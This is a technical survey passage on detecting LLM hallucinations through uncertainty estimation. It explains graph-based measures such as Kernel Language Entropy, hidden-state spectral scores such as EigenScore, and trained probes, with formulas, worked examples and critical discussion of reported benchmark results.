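The eigenvalue sum gives one number per question, so "Paris" and "Lyon" still get the same score, as they do with semantic entropy. Lin and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty about a question from confidence in a single answer. An answer close to most of the other samples deserves more confidence than an outlier.

Degrees provide both numbers. For $m$ sampled answers, confidence in answer $j$ is its degree divided by $m$, and uncertainty about the question is the average dissimilarity over all pairs:

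$$C_{\mathrm{Deg}}(j) = \frac{D_{jj}}{m}, \qquad U_{\mathrm{Deg}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j}(m - D_{jj}).$$

In the "Lyon" case, each Paris answer has a confidence of 0.75 and "Lyon" has 0.25. The uncertainty is $(1+1+1+3)/16 = 0.375$. With "France" as the fourth answer, each Paris answer has a confidence of 0.875 and "France" has 0.625, and the uncertainty falls to 0.19.

This measure doesn't require eigenvalues, and the spectrum often adds little to it. If no eigenvalue of $L$ exceeds 1, then $U_{\mathrm{EigV}}$ is the sum of $1-\lambda_k$ over all eigenvalues, which equals the trace of $D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$ (the total of its diagonal), or $\sum_j 1/D_{jj}$. In the "France" case this is $3/3.5 + 1/2.5 = 1.26$, as before. Both measures are then functions of the same degrees, so they are likely to rank questions in a similar order.

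Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest few eigenvalues of $L$. It treats their entries as coordinates, so each answer is a point in space. Confidence in an answer is the negative of its distance from the centre of all the points. Uncertainty about the question is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. With two eigenvectors in the "Lyon" case, each Paris answer is 0.29 from the centre, "Lyon" is 0.87 from it, and the uncertainty is 1. The builder must choose how many eigenvectors to use.

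None of these confidences is a probability of being right. A builder who needs probabilities has to calibrate the scores on labeled answers.

### Results from 2023

Lin and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from LLaMA, LLaMA 2, OPT and GPT-3.5 on three question-answering datasets. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer, and about 95% of its judgments were correct in a human check. They mainly measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system discards more of the most uncertain questions. The table gives this area, in percent, for TriviaQA.

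| Questions ranked by | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 61.2 | 76.2 |
| Number of semantic groups | 78.8 | 91.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 79.2 | 94.0 |
| Eccentricity | 84.7 | 93.1 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 85.0 | 93.1 |
| Degree measure | 85.3 | 93.1 |
| Perfect order | 87.0 | 96.5 |

With LLaMA-13B, the graph measures nearly reached the best possible value. Keeping only the half of the questions with the lowest degree-based uncertainty raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. But semantic entropy performed better than the graph measures with LLaMA 2, so even the original study did not show that a graph always helps. Confidence in single answers usually predicted their correctness better than uncertainty about the question did. Three samples per question gave much of the benefit.

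The three graph measures differ by less than a point in each column. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of similarity mattered more than the choice of measure, and that entailment worked best. One of their examples suggests why. A model asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating gave fragments such as "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Hardly any of these contradict each other, so a graph built from the absence of contradiction shows strong agreement. They also don't entail each other, so the entailment graph correctly gives high uncertainty.

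These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of interest as the origin of the method. Like semantic entropy, the method still needs varied samples and misses errors that the model repeats in every sample.

### Kernel Language Entropy

*Kernel Language Entropy* (KLE; Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the graph but replaces the eigenvalue sum with an entropy. KLE first turns the graph's Laplacian into a heat kernel.

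Imagine placing one unit of heat on one answer and letting it flow along the edges for a time $t$. The heat kernel is the table of how much heat reaches each node from each starting node. Heat spreads quickly within a tight group and slowly across weak links. With the plain Laplacian $L = D - W$, the kernel is the matrix exponential

$$K = e^{-tL},$$

which has the same eigenvectors as $L$, with each eigenvalue $\lambda$ replaced by $e^{-t\lambda}$. The next step rescales the kernel so that each of the $N$ diagonal entries is $1/N$:

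$$\hat K_{ij} = \frac{K_{ij}}{N\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}}.$$

The trace of $\hat K$ is therefore 1. Its eigenvalues $\mu_i$ are non-negative and add up to the trace, so they can stand in for probabilities in the usual entropy formula:

$$\mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_i \mu_i \log \mu_i .$$

This is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states.

KLE's edge weights also differ from those of Lin and colleagues. For each direction, KLE adds 1 if the NLI model chooses entailment, 0.5 if it chooses neutral and 0 if it chooses contradiction. Two Paris answers therefore have an edge weight of 2, "Paris" and "France" have 1.5, and "Paris" and "Lyon" have 0. Semantic Density, a related method, also treats neutrality as halfway between entailment and contradiction. According to the overview *Where Is Uncertainty Observed? (2026)*, it sets the expected squared distance between two answers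 to the probability of contradiction plus half the probability of neutrality.

The table compares the scores for the four Olympics answers, with KLE at its default setting of $t=0.3$.

| Fourth answer | Discrete semantic entropy | Eigenvalue sum | Degree uncertainty | KLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also Paris | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| "France" | 0.56 | 1.26 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| "Lyon" | 0.56 | 2 | 0.38 | 1.11 |

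All three graph measures put "France" between full agreement and "Lyon", but semantic entropy does not. KLE is not zero for four answers that agree, because the heat has not yet spread evenly. The score falls to about 0.15 with ten such answers. KLE values are therefore not comparable across different numbers of samples, and a threshold set for one number will not work for another.

The time $t$ controls how far the method merges similar answers. At $t=0$ no heat has moved, every answer counts as a separate meaning, and the entropy in the "Lyon" case is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. As $t$ grows, heat spreads evenly among the Paris answers but never reaches "Lyon", and the entropy approaches 0.56, the discrete semantic entropy. But if the graph connects all the answers, even weakly, a large $t$ lets heat spread everywhere and the entropy goes to 0. Nikitin and colleagues therefore chose $t$ by adding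 edges to artificial graphs and avoiding values at which the entropy collapsed too soon. This procedure needs no labeled data and worked about as well as tuning $t$ on labeled questions.

They also proved that KLE can reproduce semantic entropy for any grouping. The proof uses a kernel with one block for each group. In a group with probability $p$ and $n$ answers, every entry of the block is $p/n$. The block's only non-zero eigenvalue is $p$, so the von Neumann entropy of the kernel equals the entropy over the groups. In the "Lyon" case, every entry in both blocks is 1/4, and the non-zero eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4. The theorem doesn't show that the heat kernel detects errors better than semantic entropy, which has to be tested by experiment.

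Nikitin and colleagues tested Kernel Language Entropy (KLE) on 12 models and five datasets, sampling ten answers per question. The answer to be judged was generated separately at temperature 0.1, and Llama 3 8B Instruct labeled it right or wrong against the reference. KLE with the heat kernel beat the existing methods in most of the 60 combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 2 70B Chat, its AUROC averaged 0.79 over the five datasets, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for P(True). With Falcon 40B Instruct, the averages were 0.79 for KLE, 0.75 for semantic entropy and 0.74 for P(True). The best version needs only the text of the answers, but for models without instruction tuning, Nikitin and colleagues suggest mixing in a kernel based on token probabilities.

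Sampling the answers takes most of the computation. Comparing every pair of answers in both directions takes 90 runs of the NLI model for 10 answers and 380 for 20. Calculating the eigenvalues of a 10-by-10 matrix takes almost no time by comparison.

### Replacing the NLI model with embeddings

An embedding model turns each text into a vector, with similar meanings giving nearby vectors. It processes each answer once instead of each pair twice, and the similarities are then computed from the vectors with simple arithmetic. If the choice of similarity matters most, using embeddings instead of pairwise comparisons could also change accuracy.

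*CSS* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2024) computes the three measures of Lin and colleagues from features produced by the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The experiments covered LLaMA, OPT and GPT-3.5, and mostly labeled answers by their word overlap with the reference. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve was on average 1.5 to 2 points higher with CLIP features than with NLI weights. The gain in AUROC was less consistent. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the eigenvalue sum scored 0.834 with NLI and 0.823 with CLIP.

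Ao and colleagues report that CLIP took 2.3 seconds for a pair of texts in their implementation, compared with 1.2 seconds for the earlier method. At that rate, the 190 pairs among 20 answers would take over seven minutes, while generating the answers took 30 to 50 seconds, so the reported times may be per question rather than per pair. The paper combines the eigenvalue sum with $D-W$, which gives the misleading result for "France" described above, so anyone reproducing the method should check which Laplacian the code uses.

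Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, made the same substitution in KLE. They put the question in front of each answer, compute a vector $e_i$ with an open embedding model called BGE, and set the edge weights to

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The heat kernel, $t=0.3$ and the entropy are unchanged. The new setting $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. At the chosen $\sigma=0.1$, two answers at distance 0.1 have a weight of 0.61, and two at distance 0.3 have a weight of only 0.01. In effect, only near-identical answers remain connected, so the method moves back towards sorting answers into hard groups.

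The test used six open 7-billion-parameter models (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with and without instruction tuning) and the same five datasets as the KLE study, with 400 questions from each. These are the AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | KLE | EGKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
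| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| All five | 0.792 | 0.766 | 0.793 |

EGKE and semantic entropy are tied. Compared with the other methods, EGKE did worst on arithmetic, perhaps because an embedding model places sentences with different numbers close together. The comparison also favored EGKE, because Sankalpana and colleagues chose $\sigma = 0.1$, the smallest of seven values they tried, using the same datasets. At 0.2 the average AUROC drops to about 0.77, level with KLE. Someone building a detector would therefore need labeled data from the intended application to choose $\sigma$, so EGKE loses some of KLE's convenience.

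More surprisingly, KLE did worse than semantic entropy, the method it was supposed to improve on. This may be partly because semantic entropy scored lower in the KLE study, where it averaged 0.70 and 0.75 for the two largest models. It averaged 0.79 both here and in the study by Farquhar and colleagues, although the sets of models were not the same. The advantage of a heat kernel over hard groups is not well established. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* tested 46 scores, including black-box graph measures, and also found that their ranking changed considerably between tasks and models.

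Comparisons between methods are hard to interpret when each method uses its own similarity measure. McCabe and Huang avoided this by running KLE, the eigenvalue sum and semantic entropy with the same NLI model. Two papers may also use the same name for different scores. For example, *From Tokens to Semantics (2026)* computes the eigenvalue score from cosine similarities between 3,072-dimensional embeddings and applies a threshold of 0.1 to the Laplacian's eigenvalues.

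### Graphs with a direction

Averaging the two directions of entailment hides whether one answer is vaguer or more specific than another. "France" is vaguer than "Paris", and "Paris, in May" is more specific, but both have an average similarity of 0.5 to "Paris". A directed graph keeps the two entailment probabilities as separate edges.

Da, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, built such a graph and used the random-walk Laplacian

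$$L_{\mathrm{rw}} = I - D_{\mathrm{out}}^{-1}A .$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the probability that answer $i$ entails answer $j$, and $D_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the diagonal matrix of $A$'s row sums. Each row of $D_{\mathrm{out}}^{-1}A$ sums to 1, so it gives the probabilities for the next step of a random walk along the graph's directed edges. The score is again the sum of $\max(0, 1-\lambda_k)$. An asymmetric matrix can have complex eigenvalues, for which this formula is undefined, so an implementation needs a rule for handling them, such as using only the real parts.

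Logical Graph Uncertainty (LGU), by Dong and colleagues, uses direction differently, and its default version does not use eigenvalues. It groups the answers as semantic entropy does and draws an arrow from each group to every group it entails. A group with no incoming arrow is a root, one of the most specific answers. Each root receives its own probability plus that of every group it entails. LGU rescales these totals to add up to 1 and multiplies their entropy by $1 + I$, where $I$ is the share of pairs of roots that contradict each other.

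For three Paris answers and a fourth one, using entailment probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, the scores are as follows.

| Fourth answer | Symmetric eigenvalue sum | Directed eigenvalue sum | LGU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris, in May" | 1.26 | 1.25 | 0 |
| "France" | 1.26 | 1.75 | 0 |
| "Lyon" | 2 | 2 | 1.12 |

The directed sum scores a vague outlier almost as badly as a contradiction. The random walk can move from "Paris" to "France" but never back, so "France" behaves almost like a separate part of the graph. LGU counts both outliers as full agreement, because "Paris" implies "France" and "Paris, in May" implies "Paris". LGU's result seems more sensible for detecting wrong answers about the city.

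But LGU can underestimate uncertainty when one answer is more specific than the rest. Suppose nine answers say "in the 1920s" and one says "in 1926". The root is "in 1926", which receives all the probability, so the uncertainty is 0. If the system then returns "in 1926", the user gets a year that only one of the ten samples supports.

Da and colleagues measured only a small gain from direction. They added word overlap to the edge weights and averaged the directed score with each of the older scores, after putting both on a common scale. They also had a language model (Llama 3) rewrite vague answers before the comparison, such as expanding "Three high" to a full sentence about three high-school students becoming heroes. GPT-3.5 provided the labels. For answers from GPT-3.5 on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, the AUROC of the symmetric eigenvalue sum with entailment weights rose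 only from 0.677 to 0.681, and its area under the accuracy-rejection curve rose from 0.536 to 0.563. The AUROC of counting semantic groups rose much more, from a near-chance 0.510 to 0.666. The full method changes several things at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of direction. The rewriting step also risks adding content that the original answer lacked.

Dong and colleagues tested LGU on four question-answering datasets with eight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. It had the best average rank of the methods compared, and its AUROC was up to 7.1% higher than semantic entropy's on questions whose sampled answers differed in specificity. The method depends on the NLI model's judgements of contradiction, which were the same in both directions for 92.8% of pairs. LGU has no settings to tune, and its running time grows with the square of the number of answers, whereas KLE's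 grows with the cube. This difference hardly matters for ten answers because the NLI comparisons take far longer than the matrix calculation.

*SeSE (2025)* is another method for directed graphs of answers. It arranges the answers in a tree of nested groups and chooses the tree with the lowest structural entropy, a measure of how much information the graph's structure contains. A set of answers with several closely related subgroups can therefore score lower than a set with the same number of unrelated groups.

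### A graph of candidate tokens

All these methods need several answers, but *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2026) applies the idea behind KLE to a single answer by building a small graph for each token the model writes. The nodes are the most likely candidate tokens for that position, so the method needs gray-box access.

Ordinary token entropy does not distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. For example, if a model has written "$1," and the candidates for the next token are "699" and "499", they contradict each other and the price is in doubt, whereas a choice between "an" and "the" leaves only the wording in doubt.

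To tell them apart without an NLI model, Dentan and colleagues count which tokens appear directly before or after each candidate in Wikipedia. Numbers such as "699" and "499" appear in similar places, so either could replace the other and change the meaning. If $N_i$ is the set of the most frequent neighbours of candidate $i$, the edge weight is

$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{\min(|N_i|,|N_j|)},$$

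so candidates that share all their neighbours have no edge. The weight is set to 1 if one candidate is the beginning of the other. Synonyms could also share neighbours and look like contradictions. In a check on 100 pairs of each kind, synonyms received substantially higher weights than words that were merely related.

The method then combines the heat kernel $\kappa$ of this graph with the candidates' probabilities. If $\Pi$ is the diagonal matrix of these probabilities, the combined kernel is $\Pi^{1/2}\kappa\,\Pi^{1/2}$ divided by its trace, and the score is the von Neumann entropy of the combined kernel. The score is high only if several candidates are likely and they contradict each other. A factual claim spans several tokens, so the method multiplies their scores to get one score for the claim.

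The evaluation used 698 outputs from 16 models in English, French, German and Spanish, divided into 9,359 claims with human labels. The main competitor was claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which checks alternative tokens with an NLI model. CCP had the higher AUROC overall, but Kernel Token Contradiction did better on the claims each method ranked most suspicious. Up to the point where a method had found 20% of all errors, average precision was 0.78 for Kernel Token Contradiction and 0.69 for CCP, so about 22% and 31% of their flags, respectively, would be false alarms.

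The difference in computing time is larger. Kernel Token Contradiction added 5.6% to the time the model took to generate its answer, running on a CPU. CCP settings with a similar AUROC added 46% on a GPU and up to 369% on a CPU. Sampling ten extra answers would add roughly 1,000% to the computation, although a server can generate them in parallel.

The graph contributes only part of the accuracy. With four neighbours per token, the area under the full precision-recall curve was 0.476 for the combined kernel, 0.452 for the probabilities alone and 0.404 for the graph alone. Dentan and colleagues selected the best 8 of 30 settings on the human-labeled data. The same settings kept their balance of speed and accuracy on 4,673 further outputs, but these outputs had no human labels.

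## Hidden-state spectra and trained probes

NLI and embedding models compare sampled answers using only their text, but the LLM also computes its own vectors for each answer while generating it. Each token's hidden state depends on the tokens before it, so the hidden state of the last token can encode the meaning of the whole answer. The vectors for ten sampled answers should point in nearly the same direction if the answers agree, and spread out if they name different cities. The spread can therefore serve as a proxy for disagreement in meaning. Measuring it requires white-box access to the LLM but no second model.

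With white-box access, a builder can also train a probe to predict from a single hidden state whether an answer is wrong, without generating extra answers.

### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced a measure of this spread called EigenScore.

1. Sample $K$ answers, usually ten at temperature 0.5.
2. For each answer, take the hidden state of its last token at the middle layer.
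3. Subtract from each vector the average of its own entries. Put the dot product of centred vectors $i$ and $j$ in row $i$, column $j$ of a $K \times K$ matrix $\Sigma$.
4. Add $\alpha = 0.001$ to every diagonal entry, compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ and average their logarithms:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log \lambda_i .$$

Chen and colleagues call $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix. It resembles the adjacency matrix of a semantic graph, with dot products as edge weights.

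Two answers are enough to see how the score works. Suppose their centred vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity $s$. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $1+s$ and $1-s$. Their product, $1-s^2$, is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span, which shrinks to zero as the vectors line up. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the small $\alpha$ is there to keep the score finite. With base-10 logarithms, the scores are as follows.

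| Similarity $s$ | Eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$ | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.001, 1.001 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.501, 0.501 | −0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.901, 0.101 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 2.001, 0.001 | −1.35 |

Most of the drop comes between 0.9 and 1, so the score mainly separates near-identical answers from all others. The value at $s=1$ depends on $\alpha$, and a threshold set for one $\alpha$ will not suit another.

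The theoretical motivation for EigenScore is that the entropy of a Gaussian distribution equals half the log-determinant of its covariance matrix plus a constant. This makes the score a rough continuous counterpart of semantic entropy. However, ten vectors with thousands of entries each are far too few to check whether the distribution is Gaussian.

In the main experiments, EigenScore did better than simple baselines on three of four datasets. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-7B, where an answer counts as correct if its embedding is close enough to the reference answer's.

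| Dataset | Perplexity | Word overlap among samples | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

Middle layers did clearly better than early and final ones, and taking an answer's last token did better than averaging over its tokens. The benchmark by Li and colleagues nevertheless averages the tokens and uses the last layer by default, so its results for EigenScore may understate how well the original version performs.

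### What the spread picks up besides meaning

EigenScore, like semantic entropy, cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Chen and colleagues list the samples and eigenvalues for individual questions, including two that show this. When asked who has won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the Detroit Red Wings" ten times (the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens). One eigenvalue was 5.2 and the other nine were 0.001, which gives a score of −2.63. Ten correct answers of "electors" to a question about the Holy Roman Empire received the same score.

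Two other cases suggest that the vectors mix meaning with wording. Asked who said "have you no sense of decency", the model named Joseph Welch, Joseph McCarthy and Stalin across its samples. The score was −1.85, below the threshold of −1.74 for flagging an answer, so the three names counted as agreement, perhaps because they look alike. Asked when the Catholic Church stopped saying Mass in Latin, the model gave 1969 in nine of ten samples, some as the year alone and some in a sentence. The score was −1.59, above the threshold, so the different phrasings counted as disagreement. EigenScore also correlates with answer length, which makes it harder to test.

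Chen and colleagues clip extreme activations in the penultimate layer during generation to reduce repeated errors. They clip the top and bottom 0.2% of values, with limits set from 3,000 recent tokens. With clipping, the AUROC for LLaMA-7B on CoQA rose from 0.793 to 0.804, too small a gain to suggest that clipping solves the problem.

### Effective rank

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, use the same kind of vectors but replace the log-determinant with an estimate of how many distinct directions they cover. The vectors form the columns of a matrix $A$. Its singular values $\sigma_i$, the square roots of the eigenvalues of $A^{\top}A$, measure how far the columns extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives

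$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

Two identical vectors have an effective rank of 1, and two perpendicular vectors of equal length have 2. No regulariser is necessary. Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the effective number of meanings, but this is loose, since two vectors with similarity 0.9 already count as 1.62 meanings.

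The gain over older methods was tiny. With ten answers per question and four datasets, these were the average AUROCs.

| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 |

Differences this small could easily come from how the answers were labeled. Wang and colleagues count an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, is at least 0.5. With the common F-measure version of ROUGE-L and the reference "Paris", the answer "It was Paris" scores exactly 0.5 and passes, while "The 1900 Games took place in Paris" scores 0.25 and counts as a hallucination. The method's speed advantage is more solid. It takes 9.5 seconds per question on average, compared with 11.7 for semantic entropy, because it doesn't need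 to run an NLI model.

### Spectral signals from a single answer

Wang and colleagues also computed effective rank across neighbouring layers of a single answer, to avoid generating ten, but the AUROC was only about 0.57. They argue that within a single answer, sampling randomness hides most of the signal from missing knowledge.

Other methods use the spread of the tokens within one text. According to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025), a detector called LLM-Check applies EigenScore's log-determinant to the token vectors of one answer (it also has a version for attention maps). Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, count singular values instead. The model reads the text once, the hidden states of its $T$ tokens at one layer form a matrix, and the score is the number of singular values that are at least a fraction $1/\tau$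 of the largest:

$$D_\tau = \#\{\,i : \sigma_i \ge \sigma_1/\tau\,\}.$$

For singular values of 10, 4, 2 and 0.5 and $\tau = 5$, the cut-off is 2 and the score is 3.

A false claim may conflict with what the model has stored, and the hidden states may then encode both the claim and the conflict, which would add directions. Raimondi and colleagues prove that $q$ strong extra directions, perpendicular to the existing ones, raise the score by at least $q$. The empirical evidence that errors add such directions is modest. With Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B, D-Score had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 on FAVA, a dataset of model outputs with factual errors marked by hand, and 0.57 to 0.62 on summaries from the RAGTruth dataset. LLM-Check's hidden-state score had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.58 on FAVA and 0.52 to 0.55 on the RAGTruth summaries. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, D-Score detected errors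 in only 13% to 18% of the FAVA texts that contained them.

Even these figures are probably optimistic, because they come from the layer that did best for each model on the reported results. Some of the AUROC might also be due to text length. A text of $T$ tokens has at most $T$ singular values, so longer texts can score higher, and they also have more chances to contain an error. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that length can influence the score and leave breaking down the results by length to future work.

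*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) computes the spectrum of the hidden states as the model generates text. It joins the hidden states of several layers into one vector per token, stacks the vectors from a sliding window of recent tokens into a matrix, and recomputes the matrix's spectrum as the window moves. A window of 25 to 50 tokens gave a good balance of speed and accuracy.

To judge whether a spectrum shows structure, EigenTrack compares it with what pure noise would produce. This is where random matrix theory comes in. If $N$ vectors contain $d$ independent random entries each, with variance $v$, the Marchenko–Pastur law states that for large $N$ and $d$ the non-zero eigenvalues of their covariance matrix fall between

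$$v\,(1-\sqrt{d/N})^2 \quad\text{and}\quad v\,(1+\sqrt{d/N})^2 .$$

For 1,000 noise vectors of 250 entries with variance 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives eigenvalues between 0.25 and 2.25. An eigenvalue of 6 would be a sign of real structure. Ettori and colleagues expect spectra to drift towards the noise pattern when a model hallucinates. They train a small recurrent network on labeled examples, using 22 numbers per window, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law.

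The AUROCs are high, from 0.82 to 0.94 for models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, but the test may not measure hallucination. For each passage, the model answered either the question that belonged to it or an unrelated question written by another model. Answers to unrelated questions counted as "hallucinated", with an LLM judge as a check, so the network could have learned to recognise a mismatch between question and passage. AUROC rose sharply within the first few generated tokens, which would be useful for stopping bad answers early. However, a mismatched question would produce the same pattern.

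### Training a probe on right and wrong answers

EigenTrack already depends on labeled data. A probe uses such data more directly and drops the spectrum. The simplest kind takes one hidden state $h$ and computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $p$ is high for errors. After training, the cost is one dot product.

An early example is SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, trained for five epochs. It takes the language model's hidden state at the final token of a statement and estimates whether the statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers of OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, ranging from the 16th to the 32nd, which is the last. They trained on statements about five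 topics and tested on a sixth. The statements were ready-made sentences such as "Silver is used in catalytic converters and some electronic components", so SAPLMA learned to judge text that the language model had read rather than answers it had generated.

In free-form answers, a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it uses. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal is strongest at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". It is weaker at the end of the text, which most earlier probes used. The AUROCs below are for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the layer chosen on validation data. Middle to later layers usually worked best.

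| Score | TriviaQA | Winobias (pronouns) | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe on the last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The best version needs an extra call to a language model to find the exact answer. The second row is also useful in practice because a probe on the question can predict an error before the model writes anything.

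Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict the pattern of a model's answers to a question over 30 samples. The probes detected questions that produced more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but were much worse at detecting those on which the model mostly repeated one wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). Tan and colleagues' probe did better on repeated errors, but its task was easier because it only had to separate them from correct answers, not from other kinds of error.

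### Whether probes transfer to new datasets

A probe is of little practical use if it works only on the dataset it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above the chance level of 0.5, but the probes rarely beat the lowest token score in the exact answer, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles, or two sets of common-sense problems. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one.

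The probes are likely to transfer less well in practice than in this test, for two reasons. When a probe's AUROC on a new dataset was below 0.5, Orgad and colleagues reversed it, so that 0.3 became 0.7, but someone deploying the probe wouldn't know to do this. Orgad and colleagues also chose the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset, which requires labels from that dataset.

Even a change in a statement's surface form may make probes less reliable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested SAPLMA-style probes on transformed versions of true and false statements, using the layer that had worked best on the originals. According to its subtitle, truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance".

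### Semantic entropy as the training label

One way to improve transfer is to change what the probe predicts. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a linear probe to predict whether a question has high or low semantic entropy, so no one has to label answers as right or wrong. For each training question, they sample ten answers at temperature 1 and compute the discrete semantic entropy. They then split the questions into two groups at the threshold that makes the values within each group most alike. The probe predicts the group from one hidden state, either at the last token of the question or near the end of the answer.

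On datasets like the training data, these probes found errors about as well as probes trained on correctness. On tasks missing from the training data, they beat the correctness probes by 8 to 11 points of AUROC for three small models with short answers, and by 2 to 8 points for Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in a model's hidden states because it is a property of the model, unlike correctness, which is judged against an outside reference.

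An experiment with Llama 2 7B supports this. Adding a passage that contained the answer raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 26% to 78% and cut average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never trained on questions with passages. The probe is still an approximation, and it did not match semantic entropy computed from ten fresh samples. Its training labels mark a repeated error as low uncertainty, so it probably misses such errors too.

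### Asking about truth before reading the hidden state

*Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, a method that changes the input instead. PRISM inserts the statement into a question such as "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?" and passes the hidden state of the last token to an ordinary probe. The question should make the hidden state encode more about whether the statement is true and less about its topic.

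To test this, Zhang and colleagues computed a truth direction for each of SAPLMA's six topics by subtracting the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the cosine similarity between the directions of two topics ranged from 0.25 to 0.70. When they added a simple question about correctness, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. A probe trained on cities, for example, should therefore work better on animals, and they report that transfer did improve. However, they used labeled statements from all six topics to choose the final wording from ten candidates, so the test topics were not entirely new. PRISM also requires an extra pass through the model for each statement.

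### Probes for invented names, dates and citations

A single score is not much help with an answer of several paragraphs. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains probes that score every token as the model writes it. The paper focuses on entities such as names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries in the text.

Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the data by marking the entities in long answers and checking each one with web search. Every token gets its entity's label. But only some of an entity's tokens may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so part of the training objective uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity. The probe is placed about 95% of the way through the model's layers, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

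On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training a small number of weights added to the model (low-rank adapters, or LoRA) raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. However, the adapters change the model slightly, which may alter its answers.

The labels themselves contain errors. A human annotator who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In texts with deliberately inserted errors, the labeling procedure found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The procedure also labels an entity as invented when the search finds too little information, so a probe may learn to flag obscure facts that are true.

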